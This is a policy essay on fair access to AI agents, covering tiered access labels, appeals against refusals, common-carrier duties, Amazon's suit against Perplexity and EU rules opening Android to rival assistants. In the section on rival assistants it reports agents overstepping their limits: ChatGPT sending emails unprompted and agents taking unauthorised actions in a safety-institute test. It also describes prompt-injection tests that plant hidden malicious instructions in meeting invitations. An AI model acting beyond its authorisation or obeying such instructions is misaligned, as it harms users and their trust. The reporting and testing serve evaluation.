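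Frazier objects that a slice of GPT-7 would tie every citizen to a single private company, which could lead to "a tokenocracy of a different sort". OpenAI would decide what the model won't do, how fast it runs for people who pay nothing and when to replace it. If 260 million people owned something whose value rose and fell with OpenAI's, many might oppose even a good law that restrained the company.

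Altman has since moved towards ownership more generally, and Weeks quotes him in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* as favouring "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". Weeks objects that private schemes of this kind could replace democratic citizenship with dependence on companies, and argues that real redistribution needs legislation and progressive taxes. Legislation would at least make a person's share enforceable, unlike a company's promise.

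A public trust could meet part of the objection by holding computing capacity from several companies and letting people spend their shares with any of them. But a company that gave the trust a tenth of its capacity would lose whatever it could have earned by selling that capacity, and would try to recover the loss from its customers or investors. If the government bought the capacity instead, taxpayers would pay, and the scheme would differ from a voucher mainly in that people could sell what they did not use.

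## Rules for companies that control access

A household with guaranteed agent credit still depends on the company that supplies the agent. The company can shrink the allowance, reject an application for a stronger model or give a competitor better terms. Governments could limit this by placing duties on AI developers. Most of these duties have precedents in industries such as lending, telephones and air travel. Agents also need permission to act on websites, phones and payment systems, so some duties would have to cover the companies that control them.

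### Standard tests for each access tier

A label for AI agents could show, for each access tier, how many standard tasks a subscriber can attempt in a month, how many the agent finishes, and how long it takes at busy times. Subscribers could then compare agents without relying on each company's claims, as car buyers can with fuel-economy labels. American internet providers have had to publish labels with their prices, speeds and data limits since 2024. The EU AI Act generally requires developers of general-purpose models to describe the models' abilities and limits to businesses that build on them, but ordinary subscribers get no such description.

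Suppose a $20 plan covers 25 attempts a month at a standard insurance appeal and the agent succeeds in 55% of them, so a subscriber can finish about 14 appeals. The company then switches to a cheaper model that succeeds 40% of the time and raises the limit to 30 attempts. It could truthfully advertise 20% more usage, but the label would show that subscribers could now finish only 12 appeals.

A large developer could easily afford the tests. Running 100 tasks ten times on each of four tiers, at $24 an attempt, costs $96,000. A small company that hosts open-weight models might struggle to pay that after every update, so the duty to test should apply only to companies with more than a certain number of users.

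Companies could cheat if they recognised the test. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to run more cleanly when they detected an emissions test, and an AI company could send test tasks to a stronger model. Testers would therefore have to buy ordinary subscriptions without announcing themselves, and keep changing the tasks.

### Admission rules, reasons and appeals

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, criticises the lack of accountability for restricted tiers more than the tiers themselves. It reports that some security researchers do not understand what kind of access they have been given. It also contrasts the classified American test for restricted models with the EU AI Act, which publicly sets out the EU AI Office's powers to request information and evaluate models in Articles 91 and 92. Those powers do not help a customer whose application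 for access the developer has refused.

US credit law is a better precedent for that. A lender can still refuse a loan, but it generally has 30 days to answer a completed application, and a rejected applicant is entitled to the specific reasons. The same approach for AI would require developers to publish their criteria, meet a deadline, explain each refusal and allow appeals to someone outside the company. Anthropic already publishes criteria and target times for its security programme, so the main additions would be binding deadlines and the outside appeal.

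Europe has started to apply similar rules to AI assistants on Android phones. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains that Google may limit some sensitive phone features to assistants that meet published conditions, but must decide each application within four weeks. Wolters Kluwer Legal Blogs' *Keeping the Gate* (2026) identifies ways Google could weaken the rule. One condition, that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", is hard to measure, and Google appoints the body that hears appeals.

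A company could also stretch a deadline by asking for one more document each week. To prevent this, the rules could require the company to list everything missing within two days, and could send late cases to the outside reviewer automatically. Approving late cases automatically would be simpler but dangerous, since a criminal could gain access by submitting more applications than the staff could review in time.

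Independent review need not cost much. If a developer refused 1,000 applicants a year and 200 appealed, reviews at $3,000 each would cost $600,000 a year.

### A hospital's application

Suppose a hospital with 40 beds and one security technician wants to use a restricted model to check whether criminals could exploit a flaw in its patient-records system. Its application under the proposed procedure might go as follows.

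| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The hospital applies and names the technician and the systems she will check |
| 2 | The developer refuses because the hospital's login is weak and nobody has confirmed that the technician may run the checks |
| 9 | The hospital reapplies with security keys and a letter from its director |
| 11 | The developer refuses again, citing security information that it cannot disclose |
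| 12 | The hospital appeals |
| 26 | An independent reviewer with clearance to see the secret information decides |

The reviewer learns that criminals took over one of the hospital's computers some months ago and used it to attack other organisations. The developer recognised the hospital's internet address from those attacks. It kept this secret because disclosing it might have shown the criminals how it tracks them.

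The reviewer upholds the refusal because the criminals may still be in the network and could use the technician's account. But she has the national cybersecurity agency warn the hospital about the infected computer, and she orders the developer to decide again within a week of the repair. In the meantime, an approved security firm uses the model to check the records system for the hospital. These steps leave the hospital much safer than an unexplained refusal would have.

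British courts do something similar in some national security cases, where a "special advocate" sees secret evidence and represents the person who cannot see it. The reviewer would have to be independent of the developer and of any agency that supplied the evidence. She could then also overturn a refusal that had no security basis, such as one meant to push the hospital towards the developer's own scanning product.

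The refusal stands while the appeal is pending, so some honest hospitals would wait 26 days for access they should have had on day 2. This delay is a real drawback, so the approved firm's help should not depend on the appeal's outcome.

### Equal terms for similar customers

Railways and telephone companies are common carriers, which means they must serve anyone who asks, on reasonable terms. Since 1934, US law has barred telephone companies from unjust discrimination between customers who buy a similar service. *AI Neutrality* (2026) recommends a comparable duty for AI developers that supply models to other companies. The precedent it uses is net neutrality, the rule Tim Wu proposed in 2003 to stop broadband companies from favouring some internet services over others. Like broadband companies, AI developers have a conflict of interest when they supply their own competitors.

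Suppose a developer charges a small appeals company $24 per case for computing, while selling its own appeals service for $25. If the small company matches that price, it has $1 a case left for software and staff, and will soon close. Lawyers call this a margin squeeze, and European courts treat it as an abuse when a dominant company does it. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *linkLine* (2009) that a company with no antitrust duty to supply its rivals can generally set its wholesale price this way. The main US statute against price discrimination doesn't protect the small company either, because it covers goods, not services.

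The small company could argue instead that the model is an essential facility, something a monopolist controls and its rivals cannot practically duplicate. American courts have used this doctrine to open up railway terminals and telephone networks, but the Supreme Court has never endorsed it. In 2004 the Court held in *Trinko* that even a monopolist usually has no duty to help its competitors.

The doctrine also fits most AI models poorly. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the global market for AI agents in May 2026, according to *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026) by the Autorité de la concurrence, France's competition authority. But they compete with one another, and open-weight models are only months behind. A restricted security model that only one developer has would fit the doctrine better.

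The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) places duties on "gatekeepers", the largest digital platforms. It covers cloud computing but not AI models, according to *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?* by Friso Bostoen and Jan Krämer. Both the EU and the US would therefore need a new law to guarantee the appeals company fair terms.

Such a law should still allow discounts for large orders or long commitments, as long as the developer publishes them and offers them to everyone who qualifies. A clinic would then pay the same as other clinics but more than a large insurer. Equal terms would protect small customers from favouritism but do little to reduce the advantages that large customers get from their size.

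Developers could get around the duty by designing a discount for which only one customer qualifies, or by charging everyone the same price but giving rivals slower service. Regulators would need to compare speed and reliability as well as prices. A strict rule could also discourage useful private deals, since a developer that gave one struggling startup a low price might have to offer it to hundreds of others.

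### Head starts for partners and staff

Developers could base early-access rules on stock-market rules. Since 2000, listed American companies that tell selected investors something important have generally had to tell the public at the same time, unless those investors agree to keep the information confidential. Similarly, a developer could give partners a new model early if they agreed to use it only for security repairs. Under such an agreement, the roughly 20 companies that got GPT-5.6 first could have used it to fix their software but not to build their next product.

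A rule that lets partners with early access use an agent to repair old code, but not to write new code, would be hard to enforce because the same agent does both. The developer could check a sample of each partner's use and exclude partners that broke the rule from the next early release. A developer might also call a favoured customer a "joint researcher" to avoid the limit, so the rule should depend on what the customer does with the model. The rule would also mean that partners find fewer faults in ordinary work before the public release.

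Security companies raise a harder problem because they sell repairs. A government could forbid any of them to sell a product based on a new model until qualified competitors had also had access to the model for 30 days. If customers with the product would repair 2% of their remaining flaws each day, they would fix about 45% of their flaws in 30 days (1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45), and the rule would delay those repairs. Giving competitors access sooner seems better than making the first company wait.

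Developers' staff need some head start because somebody has to test a model before outsiders can use it. A required pause before staff use the model for research, like the one Anthropic has tried, would limit their advantage. A developer trying to evade this rule would probably describe research as testing, so inspectors would need to see internal usage records.

### Room for small users in a shortage

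Crowded European airports have to offer half of their pool of new and returned take-off and landing slots to airlines with little or no presence there. Without this rule, established airlines could keep nearly all the slots at busy times. AI companies could similarly reserve some computing capacity at peak times for individuals and small organisations.

Suppose a company has 1,000 hours of agent time to sell during a busy hour and could sell all of it to businesses at $15 per hour of agent time. The government requires it to reserve 100 of those hours for individuals at $3 each. Individuals use 60, and the company sells the other 40 to businesses at the last minute for $15 each. The company loses 60 × ($15 − $3) = $720, or 4.8% of the $15,000 it would have earned. This doesn't include the cost to businesses whose work has to wait.

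A large customer could save $12 on every reserved hour by pretending to be many individuals. The company could make this harder by checking identity only for reserved hours, which would still let people use ordinary plans anonymously. The company could also meet its quota with a weaker model, so the rule has to specify the quality of the reserved hours as well as their number.

### Limits on submissions in consultations and disputes

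In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on net neutrality. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced 8.5 million of them, and one 19-year-old student produced 7.7 million. AI agents could make fake comments much harder to spot by giving each one a different argument and style.

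A limit on how many agents someone may run would not prevent this, because a single agent can write 10,000 comments or start other agents. Officials can more easily limit the comments they accept, for example to one per verified person. Without some limit, 10,000 comments at five minutes each would take one official 833 hours to read, or about five months of full-time work. Agencies could also use their own agents to group comments that make the same point, since US agencies are supposed to weigh arguments rather than count votes.

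An organisation could evade the limit by recruiting real people to lend their names. Identity checks could also deter people who fear retaliation, such as an employee criticising her own company. A separate service could confirm that each comment comes from a different person without telling the agency who wrote it.

Courts already limit how much one side can demand of the other. In US federal civil cases, each side may normally ask up to 25 written questions and interview up to 10 witnesses under oath before trial. An insurer with 10,000 agents could write better questions than Sally's agent, but it would normally still be limited to 25. A 2016 US law also forbids using software to get around ticket sellers' purchase limits. A landlord could accept only one application per household, which would stop an agent from submitting 50 versions.

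### Which duties conflict with misuse controls

Few of these duties would force a developer to give a dangerous model to someone it distrusts, but most need some adjustment.

| Duty | Possible conflict | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tests | Detailed hacking results could guide attackers | Publish results for ordinary tasks and give the rest to regulators |
| Reasons and appeals | A precise reason could reveal how a developer detects criminals | Let a cleared reviewer see the secret evidence |
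| Equal terms | A full common-carrier duty would rule out vetting | Compare only customers who pose similar risks |
| Limits on partners' head starts | Releasing to everyone at once would also help attackers | Allow early use for repairs |
| Reserved capacity | Little, if it covers only public models | None needed |
| Limits on submissions | Little, since they restrict misuse themselves | Protect people's anonymity |

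The common-carrier duty conflicts most directly with misuse controls. A railway can carry a passenger without knowing why she is travelling, but it would be reckless for a developer to give every paying customer a model that can help make a virus. Even a modest suspicion should be enough for the developer to refuse access to such a model, and a reviewer should overturn the refusal only if the suspicion has no reasonable basis.

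In an emergency, such as an approved user's account attacking a power company, the developer should cut off access at once and explain afterwards. A reviewer could then check the decision within three days. The Android rules already let Google suspend an approved assistant that is harming users. Wolters Kluwer Legal Blogs objects that the rules set no clear standard of evidence, which leaves Google to judge whether its own suspensions are justified.

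Shared rules could also help developers resist pressure from their governments. RUSI argues that without a common standard, each company has to negotiate with officials alone, and one already in a dispute with them has little power to refuse a request. A company could cite a published standard when refusing, though officials could still pressure it.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Websites can block a user's agent, even if the agent is good and the user got it on fair terms. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity over the Comet browser has become the main American test of whether websites may do this. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of Amazon's store, but the order never took full effect because an appeals court suspended it.

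On 4 August, the appeals court cancelled the order. The deciding question in Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) was who "accessed" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the customer's computer. Its agent sends pictures of the screen to Perplexity, which sends back instructions, but Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court therefore held that the customer accessed Amazon's computers, using the agent as a tool. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary customers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

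Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the court. Amazon had argued that the agent might not choose the best price or delivery option and that it created security risks. But according to Perplexity, Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce the risks, and only one of his examples involved a shopping website, which did not belong to Amazon.

Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider a ruling on Perplexity's tool, which Amazon called "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case continues in the district court.

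Smith limits the ruling to the facts presented and to one element of the hacking laws, so it does not establish a general right to use an agent. Smith also notes that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Sally's insurer could therefore ban agents in the terms of its customer portal and close her account if she used one. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* adds that a website can sometimes sue for trespass. eBay used such a claim in 2000 to stop an auction-search company whose software generated about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic, though California's highest court later required proof of damage in such cases.

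The same paper proposes that people who are entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an authorised agent. In return, the agent should identify itself, and websites should disclose how they treat agents. These duties have to apply together, because if agents must identify themselves but websites can still block them for any reason, the agents that comply will fare worst. Amazon, for example, could have blocked Perplexity's agent if the agent had identified itself.

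A duty to admit agents would burden websites, because agents can visit far more pages than people do and don't look at advertisements. Websites should therefore be able to limit requests and perhaps charge for heavy use. Websites might evade the duty by giving agents slower pages or repeated puzzles to solve, so a regulator would need to compare how long the same purchase takes with and without an agent. In a January newsletter, the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, suggested that Amazon should have to give every agent provider equal access and that a neutral body should set security standards, so that Amazon could not use safety as an excuse to exclude providers.

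### Opening phones to rival assistants

Products from different companies are interoperable when they work together. An assistant on a phone needs interoperability more than most apps do. To rearrange a meeting, it has to read an email, check the calendar and send a reply, which it can do only if the phone's operating system allows it.

Google's assistant, Gemini, can do much more than its rivals on Android phones, which around 60% of mobile users in the EU have. Article 6(7) of the EU's Digital Markets Act requires gatekeepers such as Google to give outside companies the same access to operating-system features as their own services have. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, sees the Android case as the first important test of whether the EU will use this rule to stop one company from dominating consumer AI.

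The decision of 16 July covers 11 features, including activating an assistant by voice and letting it operate other apps in the background. Google must provide these features free of charge and give third parties new functions when its own services get them. Most of the changes are due by August 2027. Google has appealed to the EU's General Court.

Interoperability can increase security risk because each assistant a person connects gives another company access to data it could leak or misuse. If each assistant has a 1% chance a year of leaking its user's email, someone who connects three faces a yearly risk of about 3%. But interoperability can also lower the risk, because people can replace their phone's built-in assistant with a more careful one only if the rival works properly on the phone.

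The decision lets Google require certification for five features, such as operating apps and searching their stored data. Bologa (2026), in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI*, points out that Google may not require it for live access to the microphone, camera and screen, although users must still consent. A user may well understand why an assistant needs to hear a conversation but not know whether the company can keep the recording safe. Users can also turn off the certification requirement for a particular assistant, and Google warns that scammers could persuade them to do so.

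The danger from rivals' agents is real, although Google has a commercial interest in emphasising it. Bologa cites a researcher's report that ChatGPT sent emails from the researcher's account after being told only to "continue". In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute found no resulting harm, and it had deliberately weakened the safeguards, so ordinary phone assistants may behave much better.

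Bologa suggests testing each assistant with a meeting invitation that contains hidden malicious instructions, an attempt to send data to an unapproved service, and a calendar permission that the user has withdrawn. Google's own assistant should face the same tests. This seems right, since a competitor shouldn't be excluded for failing a test that Gemini would also fail.

A gatekeeper can formally comply and still be slow to help. The European Commission's Android decision is binding, but the Commission can't impose a fine in that kind of proceeding. It can fine a company in a separate case, and it did so a week after the Android decision. The Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) covers penalties for favouring Google's own services in search results and for restricting how businesses on its app store could direct customers to other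 ways to buy.

### App stores and payment firms

An app store can keep an agent off a phone. The DMA requires the largest stores to give businesses fair and non-discriminatory terms, and still lets them reject malicious software. But agents change every few weeks, so a store that takes a month to approve each of a rival's updates could keep the rival's agent permanently behind the store owner's. A rule that the owner's updates must wait in the same queue as everyone else's would remove much of the incentive to delay.

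Payment firms have a stronger reason for caution, since they and the shops bear most of the cost of fraud. Under US law, a credit-card holder is liable for at most $50 of unauthorised charges. It is less clear who should pay if a customer authorises an agent to buy one printer and it buys ten. Giving the agent a separate card number with a $200 limit would cap the loss without banning agents. A rule could then require payment firms to accept any agent that meets a public security standard, not just their business partners' agents. Payment firms might respond by charging agents from other companies a large "risk" fee, so they should have to justify such fees with fraud figures.

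### When the agent becomes the gatekeeper

Opening websites and phones to agents could just move power from the companies that control them to the companies that supply the agents. Bostoen and Krämer distinguish the risk that platforms shut agents out from the risk that powerful agents steer customers away from other businesses. They find the DMA surprisingly well suited to the near-term problems. It already requires gatekeepers to let users uninstall non-essential built-in agents, and it could require them to offer a choice of agents if regulators designate the built-in one as a virtual assistant. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* is more sceptical of applying a law designed around the older technology giants to a market that may develop differently.

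The companies that dominated the last generation of platforms have a large advantage. The Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, published in November 2026, warns that agents could concentrate market and political power in a few companies. Colville, presenting the report, counts 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products that the two companies can use to support their assistants. He expects a dominant agent to charge merchants high commissions and to favour businesses that pay for placement.

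Such commissions could also raise prices for people without agents. Suppose one agent handles 30% of a shop's sales and takes 15% of each. The shop loses 4.5% of its revenue, and if it charges everyone the same price, it has to raise prices by about 4.7% to make up the loss. Customers who don't use the agent then pay part of its commission.

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Lazar, Kapoor and Kolt (2025) argue for agents that serve their users' interests. They warn that agents controlled by platform companies could increase surveillance and make it harder for users to leave those platforms. An agent that compares prices across every shop could make customers less dependent on Amazon, while one supplied by a shopping platform might show them only the products that earn the platform the most.

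The law already requires human agents, such as solicitors, to put their clients' interests first and disclose conflicts, which offers a model for AI agents. In the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, Sally Hubbard argues that policymakers should ensure either that AI agents work for their users or that users understand when an agent works for a company. Disclosure is cheaper, but a company could bury it in a long contract. It would also do little for someone who has one free agent and can't afford another.

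A duty of loyalty would protect that person better, but it could remove the commissions that pay for her free agent. One compromise is to allow commissions as long as they don't affect what the agent recommends. Inspectors could check this by asking the agent to choose a printer twice, once with the real commission rates and once with every rate set to zero. If it chose a different printer the second time, they would have good evidence that it was not working for its user.
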